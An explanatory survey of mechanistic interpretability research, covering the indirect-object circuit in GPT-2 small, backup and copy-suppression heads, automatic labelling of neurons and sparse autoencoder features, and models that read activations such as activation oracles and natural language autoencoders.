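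The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid, and the position signal has the larger effect. These heads attend to the second "John" and not to the first, so something else must already have brought the first one's position there. Another round of patching showed that this came from the duplicate-token and induction heads, which pass on the position of the earlier "John" rather than the name. Altering only the position information in their output reduced the gap between the two names by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had an effect less than 8% as large.

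The induction heads play an unexpected role here. Later heads use their output to tell where "John" first appeared. The mechanism from the two-layer model would instead copy "went", the word that followed "John" the first time. Wang's group did not work out how the induction heads produce this signal, and noted that it had skipped some checks on them for lack of time.

### What the circuit's scores mean

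On sentences from the 15 templates, the circuit's logit for "Mary" is on average 3.10 higher than its logit for "John". The difference is 3.56 in the full model, so the circuit scores 87%.

The score is weak evidence that the circuit is complete. Wang's group tried a smaller circuit, without the negative and backup heads, and its average lead was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. But the smaller circuit failed the completeness tests that remove random sets of heads or whole kinds of head, while the 26-head circuit passed them. Both circuits failed when a greedy search looked for the sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ most. With the worst set removed, the 26-head circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. Most of the sets found this way mixed several kinds of head, and the researchers did not explain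 them.

The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang's group tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", in the middle of the prompt, so that both names appeared twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

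This is better evidence of understanding than a faithfulness score, because the researchers had not used these sentences to find the circuit. The evidence is still modest, since Wang's group conceded that someone could have found the same sentences without the circuit, with enough effort. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behaviour the original analysis does not cover, so the researchers could use the circuit to predict the failure but not to fully explain it.

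### Backup heads

Wang's group was surprised to find backup heads. When the researchers ablated all three name movers together, the gap between the names fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model, found other heads that now wrote the answer, and added the eight strongest to the circuit. Before the ablation, four of these had already resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mostly followed "John". The group suggested that dropout might be the cause, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors networks that can work without them.

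This compensation, called self-repair, makes a component look less important under ablation than it is. In the most systematic study of self-repair, Rushing and Nanda concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They varied a component's signal in steps, from full strength through zero to fully reversed, instead of only removing it. A backup that switches on after a failure would stay at its usual level until the signal became weak enough, and then jump. Of the 81 components they measured, 68 instead changed linearly with the signal. Sixteen of these reinforced the signal and weakened along with it. The other 52, which they call counterweights, opposed the signal, and their opposition weakened as the signal did. Most of their experiments use a different task, but they also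 tested the indirect-object circuit. Seven of the ten heads their method could reach there changed linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

On this view, some of what looks like a backup system is an effect that was already present, and ablation only makes it visible. This leaves three of the ten heads unexplained, but it suggests that researchers could find such heads without ablating anything first. In the other task, how strongly one component opposed another was related to how closely its input weights matched the other's output, and researchers can read both from the model's parameters.

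### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit makes up 1.1% of all combinations of attention head and token position, but this figure leaves out the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in GPT-2 small's layers. Wang's group left the MLPs running in all its experiments. Ablating any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task, so the MLPs do something essential that the circuit doesn't include. The group also did not analyse the layer norms, which rescale the residual stream before it enters each component, or explain how the S-inhibition heads come to attend to the second "John".

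The circuit also leaves a larger gap, because it describes its 26 heads only on sentences from the 15 templates and omits everything else they do. For example, it describes the negative name movers as lowering the logit of "Mary". This is correct, but it is one instance of a rule that has nothing to do with names or indirect objects. McDougall and colleagues later showed that a head in GPT-2 small pushes down any token that the model is about to predict. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, call heads of this kind copy-suppression heads, which attend to earlier words and lower the probability of those that the model already predicts strongly. Tigges's group noted that nobody had yet characterised what the name movers do across ordinary text.

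### Other cases

Other circuits also score highly while leaving large parts of the model out of the explanation. Goldowsky-Dill's group studied how GPT-2 small continues "The organization estimates that 40-", where it tends to predict a somewhat larger number. Two attention heads recovered 72.8% of the behaviour, and eight of the 144 recovered 98.0%, with all the MLPs left intact. The researchers chose the heads by adding them in order of their individual effect.

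The score of 98.0% covers how the model uses the number's value, but not how it determines that it should give a number, because the researchers' comparison prompts always replaced the number with another number. Two other heads seem to help the model detect that the prompt contains a number, and this swap leaves their contribution unchanged. When the researchers corrupted the input with noise, the probability that the model would continue with a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5% for one of these heads and to 83.9% for the other.

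Ahmad's group studied MLP neurons in larger models. It examined how four models from different families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, classify simple factual statements as true or false. In Llama-3-8B, one neuron accounted for 52.7% of the gap between the logits for "true" and "false". In each of the other three models, a pair of neurons accounted for between 53.9% and 56.6%. The effect is highly concentrated, since these models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, but almost half of it comes from other parts of the model. Identifying these neurons also does not explain how earlier layers compute whether a statement is true.

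### The model-organism defence

Wang's group compared its work to the study of model organisms in biology, and did not claim to have explained much of GPT-2 small. Geneticists learn from fruit flies because much of what they find also holds in other species. A detailed account of one behaviour in one small model might be useful in the same way, but only if similar circuits appear in other models.

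In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang's group again found that only a few heads directly affected the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name.

Tigges's group ran a much larger test on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The group tracked how models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters did the indirect-object task over 300 billion tokens of training. They worked out the algorithm in the smallest model, then measured how much the other models, and earlier copies of the same model, relied on each step. The steps were largely the same as in GPT-2 small, and they remained important in every model once the circuit had formed. Name movers and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer.

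The individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance did not suffer. A description of what each head does can therefore go out of date as training continues, even if the algorithm does not change.

The smallest model did the indirect-object task without the duplicate-token heads that others used. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia, where they suppressed the wrong name because it had appeared more often. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

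The size of the circuit for a task can differ even between models that share a design and training data. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random starting point. In each run, they looked for the smallest set of heads that changes the model's answer at least 90% of the time when patched from another prompt. One run needed a single head and another needed five, although the two models were almost equally accurate, at 99% and 97%. They also found that, in close cases, estimates from 100 prompts supported false claims about circuit size 38% of the time.

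These results support the view that a circuit's algorithm carries over from one model to another, but not that its specific heads do. Someone who has studied GPT-2 small knows which kinds of head to look for in another model and roughly how they will fit together. They still have to find the heads in each new model and check whether a step is missing or an effect has changed sign.

The evidence also comes from easy tasks. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* covers four, all simple enough for small models to learn, and its findings about a stable algorithm rest on only one of them. Tigges's group thought it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more than one solution, would show a different pattern. Even for the indirect-object task, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that researchers had rarely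 tested circuits on prompts in a different format from those used to find them, and that most of these tests were qualitative. Whether the findings extend to other cases remains mostly untested, and testing it would be slow because each circuit takes weeks or months of skilled labour.

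## How much of a model do automatic labels for neurons and features cover?

In October 2024, Transluce released labels for all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The labels cost about $21,000 to produce. How much of the model's computation they explain depends on how good they are and on how much of the computation involves other components, such as attention heads.

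### The explainer-simulator method

Most later projects have adapted the method that Bills and colleagues used at OpenAI to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It involves a subject model, which contains the neurons, an explainer, which writes the labels, and a simulator, which tests them. In OpenAI's project, GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give some of the details. The method has four steps:

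1. The researchers run the subject model on a large collection of texts, 50,000 in OpenAI's case, and record how strongly the neuron fires on each token.
2. The explainer writes a short label based on the 20 texts that activate the neuron most. The researchers first rescale the activations to run from 0 to 10.
3. The simulator receives the label and some other texts, without the real activations. For each token, it gives a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the average of these numbers, weighted by probability, is its prediction.
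4. The researchers pool the tokens from all the test texts and compute the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

If *a* is the real activation on a token, *s* is the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages over all tokens, the score is:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²)

The table uses an invented neuron that fires on deadlines and a test of two short texts, "Submissions are due Friday" and "We met on Friday". It compares the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions from each of two possible labels.

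| | Submissions | are | due | Friday | We | met | on | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "deadlines" | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Every row averages 2. The squared deviations from that average add up to 104 for the real activations and 72 for the "deadlines" predictions, and the products of the paired deviations add up to 84. The score for "deadlines" is therefore 84 / √(104 × 72), or 0.97. For "days of the week", the squared deviations add up to 96 and the products to 16, so the score is 0.16. The predictions from that label miss "due" and wrongly show the neuron firing on the second "Friday".

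Squaring the score gives the share of the variance in the activations that the predictions account for, after the best possible rescaling. This is 94% for the first label and 3% for the second. Because the score is a correlation, doubling every prediction doesn't change it. A simulator can therefore score well by getting the pattern of activations right, even if all its predictions are too low.

A label's score also depends on the texts used to test it. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain few activations to predict. For this reason, OpenAI's team also tested labels on a mix of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron, which gave higher scores. Transluce used 20 strongly activating texts and five random ones for each neuron. Scores from such mixes mostly reflect how well a label describes the neuron's strongest responses.

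OpenAI's team used correlation because the test they considered better would have taken too much compute to run on every neuron. That test replaces a neuron's activations with the simulated ones, measures how much the subject model's predictions change, and compares this with the change caused by replacing the activations with their average. A label scores 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the average. This score comes closer to measuring how much of the neuron's effect the label captures.

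### Labels for every neuron

The first large set of labels covered every neuron, but most of the labels were poor. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 labels for GPT-2 XL (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8. Most of the neurons with good labels were "not very interesting", and GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives an average score of 0.160 for a sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, about the same as the "days of the week" label in the example. Scores were also lower in later layers, and they fell steeply when OpenAI applied the method to larger subject models.

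Part of the problem was the choice of neurons as the units to label. OpenAI's team also looked for directions in activation space that were easier to describe. They started from a random direction, labeled it, adjusted the direction to better match the simulator's predictions, and repeated the last two steps. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the team adjusted each direction to fit its label, so the higher score does not show that the model uses these directions.

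*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Transluce improved the labels for neurons by generating many candidates for each neuron and keeping the one with the highest score. For example, one neuron in the last layer fires on the letters "ab" inside words in several languages. Of five candidate labels, one listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" and scored 0.86. The others, including one about stability and reliability, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. To make so many tests practical, Transluce trained a small model to act as the simulator. For the final set, it sampled 25 candidates for each neuron's positive activations and 25 for its negative ones, because neurons in this model can take values of either sign.

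Choi's group compared the automatic labels with those of a human expert, one of the researchers, who spent six hours labeling 100 neurons and could revise each label after seeing its score. The automatic labels scored 0.61 on average, and the expert's 0.55. At the expert's pace, labeling every neuron in the model would take about 27,500 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work.

The expert's labels also left much of the neurons' behaviour unexplained, so matching them is not a demanding test. The scores also depend heavily on the simulator, and Transluce had trained its simulator on automatic labels similar to those it was scoring. When a general-purpose model did the simulation instead, the same automatic labels still scored slightly higher than the expert's (0.38 against 0.34), but the variance they accounted for fell from 37% to 14%, if we square the average scores. The labels for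 Llama's neurons are probably better than those for GPT-2 XL's, but the two projects used different subject models, texts and simulators, so we can't say precisely how much better.

### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source pipeline built at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The researchers used it to label sparse autoencoder features from many layers of two open models. An open 70-billion-parameter model wrote each label from 40 short passages, and the researchers estimated that a million labels would cost $200. Features scored much higher than neurons, and larger dictionaries scored higher than smaller ones.

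Paulo's group also replaced the simulator's numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions. A given feature is active in less than 0.01% of passages, so a good label must above all distinguish those passages from the rest. The new tests include passages on which the feature does not fire, which penalises the overly broad labels that simulation scoring favours. In the detection test, a model reads the label and decides which passages activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing scores agreed with human ratings somewhat better than simulation scores did, although Chen later showed that a rule that only counts the marked tokens can beat the models that read the label.

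Fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. Even so, the researchers estimated that using it to score a million labels would cost about $6,800, more than 30 times the cost of writing them. A project can therefore label a whole dictionary and check only a sample of the labels.

The labels also depend on which passages the explainer sees. Labels based on a feature's strongest activations were specific but often failed to fit its weaker ones. Labels based on the full range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, 15% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. That share fell to 5% with longer passages, so many of these features probably need more context than the labelling pipeline provides.

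Other features have no simple description in terms of the text that activates them. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the passages that activate it have no obvious pattern. Paulo's group therefore also wrote labels based on how artificially activating a feature changes the model's output. On average, the features whose input-based labels scored worst were slightly easier to describe this way. A feature with a poor label may therefore still have a clear role, which the label misses because it describes the feature's inputs instead of its effect on the output.

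### Testing the labellers on known functions

Researchers do not know the correct label for a real neuron, so they cannot check an automatic one directly. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) therefore wrote more than 2,000 functions whose correct descriptions they knew. Some did arithmetic or edited strings of letters. Others imitated a neuron that responds to a topic, or a component that recalls a fact. Many had a complication. For example, one function gives the capital of a country but returns "undefined" for countries in South America.

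The group then tested two ways of writing a description. In one, a language model was given a fixed set of example inputs and outputs, as in OpenAI's method. In the other, the model acted as an agent that chose its own inputs, formed a hypothesis from the results and tested it with further inputs. For topics, the agent based on GPT-4 succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 89% for the model given fixed examples. The agent tended to start with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to arachnids. Experiments helped more when the agent also had the examples to start from. For factual relations, this combination succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 74% for examples alone and 78% for the agent alone.

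Even the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It usually found the general pattern but missed exceptions. A description can also be good enough to tell one function from another but not to predict what the function will do. On string functions, GPT-4's agent succeeded 82% of the time when a judge had to use its description to pick the function's real behaviour out of three options, but only 23% of the time when the agent had to write code that reproduced the function's output exactly.

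### Agents that experiment on features

These results come from 2023 models, and later agents have done much better on real features. An agent can do better than a single-pass explainer because it can look for inputs that would prove its label wrong. For example, if a feature fires on "cat" and "kitten", the agent can test "puppy" and "tiger" before deciding how broad the label should be. *SAGE* (2025) assigns this work to several agents based on GPT-5, which propose explanations, design tests and review the results. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) also automates the choice of features. One agent finds features characteristic of a category of text, and another explains them.

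*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results so far, from an agent called DAFI. DAFI describes what activates a feature, what the feature causes and how the two are related, and revises these descriptions for up to ten rounds. To test a description of what activates a feature, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the shares of each set that behave as expected, so a description must do well on both. On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, DAFI scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for *SAGE*. Its descriptions of what features cause scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method that did not revise them.

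Liu's group also found that a description of what activates a feature, however accurate, often leaves out how the feature affects the model's output. A feature might respond to words about cats but, when amplified, make the model more likely to produce "cute" and "lovely". Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7% responded to one kind of thing and promoted another.

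Producing descriptions of this quality takes a lot of computation. DAFI used about 760,000 tokens per feature, roughly seven times as many as Transluce had used per neuron. At that rate, labelling the roughly 12 million active features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 9 trillion tokens. Agents are therefore more practical for examining a few hundred features of interest than for covering a whole model. Liu's group tested DAFI on a few hundred features of small models, and language models did most of the judging, although a second model agreed with 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions about output.

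### Concepts without a feature

Even a perfect label for every feature would leave out whatever the dictionary does not contain. Templeton and colleagues checked for such gaps using Claude 3 Sonnet, which can list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them. In their largest dictionary, which had 34 million features, they found matching features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A borough counted as found only if a person judged that an automatic label for one of the five most active features referred specifically to that borough. Some of the missing boroughs may therefore have had a feature with a vague label.

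The missing concepts tended to be rare ones. Templeton's group took between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories, including chemical elements and animals, and checked how often each occurred in text and whether the dictionary had a feature for it. They counted a feature as live if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. A dictionary with *N* live features had about an even chance of including a concept that appears once in every *N* tokens, and this threshold was similar for all four categories. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, which left about 12 million live ones. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features, more than 80 times as many, for an even chance of being included.

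The dictionary may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, it could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state. The reconstructed activation would then contain the information, but searching the labels for "New York City" would find nothing. The borough result therefore measures how many concepts people can find by reading labels, and the dictionary may represent more.

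Feature labels also cannot describe information that is missing from the reconstruction, because no feature represents it. Templeton's dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was in the error, the difference between the activation and its reconstruction. Gao's group put reconstructions into GPT-4 in place of the activations and found that this error can affect the model a great deal. Templeton's dictionaries also covered only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, so a full set of labels would need dictionaries for the other layers too.

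### Attention and connections

The circuit for the sentence about Mary and John consists of 26 attention heads, so labelling every MLP neuron in GPT-2 small would label none of the circuit's components. Labels for features in the residual stream can describe information that a head has moved there, but they do not identify the head or explain why it attended to one word and not another.

Researchers have begun to label attention heads, usually with separate methods. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes one that computes, directly from a head's parameters, which output tokens the head would promote for each input token, then checks whether the pairs match a known relation, such as country to capital. Another method starts from a neuron that predicts a particular word, finds the heads that activate the neuron on only some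 prompts, and has GPT-4 describe what those prompts have in common. Only two of the 16 labelling studies that the survey compares cover attention heads.

Connections are harder to cover because there are so many of them. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron can influence every neuron in later layers through the residual stream. The model therefore has fewer than half a million neurons but about 100 billion possible connections between pairs of them. Most of these connections are probably weak, but the labels do not indicate which ones matter. Two models whose neurons have identical labels could still compute different things if the neurons were connected differently.

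Choi's group acknowledged this limit, writing that its labels describe "the what, not the how", but suggested that they could be useful inputs to methods that trace causes. Researchers already use feature labels in this way, to name the parts of attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. People wrote the descriptions in the two circuit studies that Feldhus and Kopf compare. Feldhus and Kopf concluded in their November 2025 survey that automatically describing arbitrary complex circuits in natural language "remains an open challenge".

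## How do models that read activations work, and how much do they reach?

An activation-reading model describes a whole activation at one point in one text, whereas a label for a neuron or a feature describes one part of a model across many texts. For example, at the second "John" in the sentence about the drink, GPT-2 small's activation contains the name, the fact that it is a repeat and the position where it first appeared. To describe that activation from labels, someone would have to find every active feature, look up its label and combine the labels into one account. An activation-reading model takes the activation's full list of numbers and writes the account directly.

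A language model can read an activation because it already converts each token into a list of numbers before its first layer, and an activation from the same model is a list of the same length. A researcher can therefore write a prompt that asks what a placeholder, such as a question mark, means, and then replace the placeholder's numbers with the activation. Models have some ability to answer without training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a judge model compared descriptions of sparse autoencoder features with existing labels. Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions scored 40 out of 100 without training, counting the best of five attempts, and 76 with training. Models that read activations differ mainly in where the correct answers for their training come from.

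### Questions with known answers

Nobody knows everything an activation contains, so a model can't be trained on complete descriptions of activations. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) got around this by putting known content into the activations. They gave a chat model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by an unrelated request, and recorded its activations. They then trained a second model, the decoder, to use those activations to answer questions about how the chat model would behave. The instruction determined the correct answers. For some of the 16,732 examples, they withheld the activations at the instruction, so the decoder had to find traces of it in the activations for the later text. They took the activations from layer 15 of the chat model and inserted them at the decoder's input layer.

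A decoder trained only on hidden instructions might be useless for other tasks. To find out, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mixture of data and tested them on tasks unlike any in the training. They kept the data on hidden instructions and added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. They also added a task that needs no labels, in which the decoder receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. The full mixture had about a million examples, with activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model.

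Instead of replacing the placeholder's numbers, Karvonen and colleagues added the activation to them:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's own residual stream at the placeholder, early in the network, and *v* is the activation from the subject model. The rescaling gives the added vector the same length as *h*, so the oracle can accept activations from any layer, or the difference between two activations, without adjustment. However, the rescaling also removes the information in the length of *v*.

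Training on varied tasks helped. With the number of examples fixed at 400,000, a mixture in which 60% of the examples involved predicting the surrounding text did better on most tests than a mixture without that task. This matters for coverage because any text can supply more examples of this kind.

One test used facts that were not in the text given to the model. The researchers fine-tuned models, or trained them further on a narrow set of data, using biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave a fine-tuned model only the words "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food. The oracle had been trained only on the original model, which had not learned about Maria Silva. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained reader to about 14% with the full training. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. The fine-tuned open models answered more than 80%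 of such questions when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what these models could report. However, the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions, which suggests that some of the gap may exist because the facts were not firmly present in the activations.

The test leaves the facts out of the text because an oracle might otherwise reconstruct the original words from the activations and answer by reading them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound and notes that such an oracle could match the scores of one that detects something deeper. The paper also finds faults in the data on hidden instructions and in the text-prediction task. Its partial remedies include giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions at once and training it on text that the subject model wrote.

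The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings moved the scores by up to 10 percentage points. Karvonen's group did not train its oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often answered even when they had little evidence. A researcher must also suspect something before asking about it, so an oracle's coverage depends partly on which questions are asked.

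### Answers from a short list of concepts

An oracle's answer comes with no indication of which part of the activation it rests on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this at Transluce by putting a bottleneck between the activation and the decoder. An encoder reduces the activation at each token to 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768:

*a*′ = *W*₂ · Top16(*W*₁*a* + *b*)

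Each of the 32,768 rows of *W*₁ is a direction that stands for one concept, and *W*₁*a* + *b* gives each concept a score. Top16 keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and *W*₂ converts the result into input for the decoder. The decoder does not receive the original activation. Because the encoder does not receive the question, it cannot tailor its output to a particular answer.

The encoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to pass on whatever helps the decoder predict text instead of learning to rebuild the activation. The researchers cut web pages into passages of 48 tokens, and the subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read the first 32 tokens of each. The encoder compressed the subject model's layer-15 activations at the last 16 of those 32 tokens, and from this the decoder predicted the 16 tokens that followed. After 72 million tokens of this training, the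 researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the subject model had assumed about its user, such as the user's marital status.

They left age and gender out of this second stage and then tested the decoder on them. It did about as well as a decoder that read the full activations, if the first stage had used at least 36 million tokens. It did poorly when a sparse autoencoder replaced the encoder. So 16 concepts per token can be enough for questions of this kind, but only if the encoder and decoder are trained together.

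The bottleneck hurt the decoder's performance on harder questions. In one test, a request for dangerous instructions was disguised so that the subject model would comply, and the decoder had to recognise the dangerous action from the activations. On the most complicated disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate, even though it had never been trained on full activations. More training data may not fix this, because the concepts' interpretability scores began to level off beyond 100 million tokens, and sparse autoencoders that could use 50 features per token overtook them.

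A person can check the decoder's answer against the concepts behind it. When Llama refuses to help build a bomb, it usually cites users' safety. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of its answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentions legal contexts. This only weakly supports those answers, because the same label covers full stops and references to future events.

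The check works better for an arithmetic error. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. About 30% of the decoder's answers mentioned dates and times, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. The concept list made dates a plausible cause, but the evidence that they are a cause comes from earlier experiments, in which suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error.

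### Answers from experiments on the model

Li's group took its training answers from interpretability experiments. It trained models to answer three kinds of question about a subject model:

- What kind of text activates a given feature?
- How would the prediction for "Paris is the capital of" change if some of the activations came from "Rome is the capital of" instead?
- Would the answer to a multiple-choice question change if the prompt did not include a hint?

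The answers to questions about what activates a feature came from the feature's label. For the other questions, the researchers ran the experiment and recorded the result. These questions go beyond labels because they are about what an activation or a piece of the prompt causes. A trained model can then predict the result of a new experiment without anyone running it.

The table shows results with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, as the subject model. A prediction counts as correct only if it is right about both whether the output changes and what it becomes.

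| Model making the prediction | Patching outcomes | Hint-removal outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

A trained copy of the subject model described the subject's activations better than a different model did. Li and colleagues attribute this to the copy's privileged access to its own internals, but much of the advantage seems to come from not having to convert the activations into its own format. In tests on whole activations, descriptions by a trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 on the simulator's correlation measure, while those by the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.13. When the researchers first trained the larger model to convert the smaller one's activations, its score rose to 0.34.

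The training needs few examples. The copy of Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, when trained on 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of those available). A project could therefore use a slow, expensive agent to label a small sample of features and train a model to label the rest.

Predicting an experiment's outcome falls far short of describing a mechanism. The patching questions concerned short factual sentences, and each experiment replaced the activations in a quarter of the layers at once. Even on these questions, the best model got more than a third of the outcomes wrong.

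### How a natural language autoencoder works

Models that learn to read activations from hidden instructions, upcoming words or experimental results can be trained only on cases where someone can obtain the right answer. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente's group at Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which largely avoids this limit. It is trained only on whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the NLA's description.

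The verbalizer, which writes the description, is a copy of the subject model. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector, using a special token to mark where the vector belongs. They multiply the activation by a fixed factor and replace the token with the result. The verbalizer then writes four or five short paragraphs.

The reconstructor is another copy of the subject model, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description inside a short fixed prompt. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, the activation that it reaches at the end is not yet the right one, because it comes from reading a description instead of the original text. A learned linear map, with a constant added, converts it into the reconstruction *ĥ*. Training tries to minimise the squared error:

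loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers first rescale every activation *h* to length 1, so the NLA has to capture an activation's direction but not its size.

Training is unstable if it starts from plain copies of the subject model, because the verbalizer has never received an activation from a middle layer as input and produces nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each cut-off text and writes down what a language model would most need to keep track of to predict what follows. For a passage on Korean history that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude's summary noted that the dynasty's name, Joseon, needed completing and that quoted speech would probably follow. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and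 the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This brings the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to between 0.3 and 0.4. Claude works only from the text, so at this stage the descriptions imitate informed guesses about what a model might represent.

The main training doesn't use the summaries. Because a description is made of discrete words, the reconstruction error can't pass back through it to adjust the verbalizer directly. The researchers use reinforcement learning instead. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Training then makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely and the others less likely. The reconstructor also keeps learning to predict the original activations from the new descriptions.

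*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an essay on the method, gives the reward as the negative logarithm of the squared error, together with a penalty on the verbalizer. The whole objective, which training tries to maximise, is:

−ln ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² − *β* · KL(current verbalizer ‖ reference verbalizer)

Because of the logarithm, halving the error adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the reward, however large the error was. KL divergence measures how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty for this divergence. In the follow-up paper *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used the verbalizer from the end of the warm start as the reference and set *β* to 0.01.

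The warm start and the KL penalty keep the descriptions readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

### What an FVE of 0.7 shows

Reinforcement learning raised the FVE of the NLAs in Anthropic's study to between 0.6 and 0.8. FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size took more training than the last. The Hugging Face model card for a released version, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, lists an FVE of 0.75 on the kind of text used to train it.

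An FVE of 0.7 means the squared error is 70% lower than if you guessed the average activation. It does not show which information reduced the error, and much of that information can be trivial. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A description could therefore get most of its score by quoting the end of a text that the researcher already has.

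Some NLAs drift toward copying the text. One version that read 12 consecutive activations reached about 0.8, but the longest passage that its descriptions copied word for word averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. Anthropic's NLAs can't copy whole contexts, because the descriptions are shorter than the texts, but they could easily include a few well-chosen quotations.

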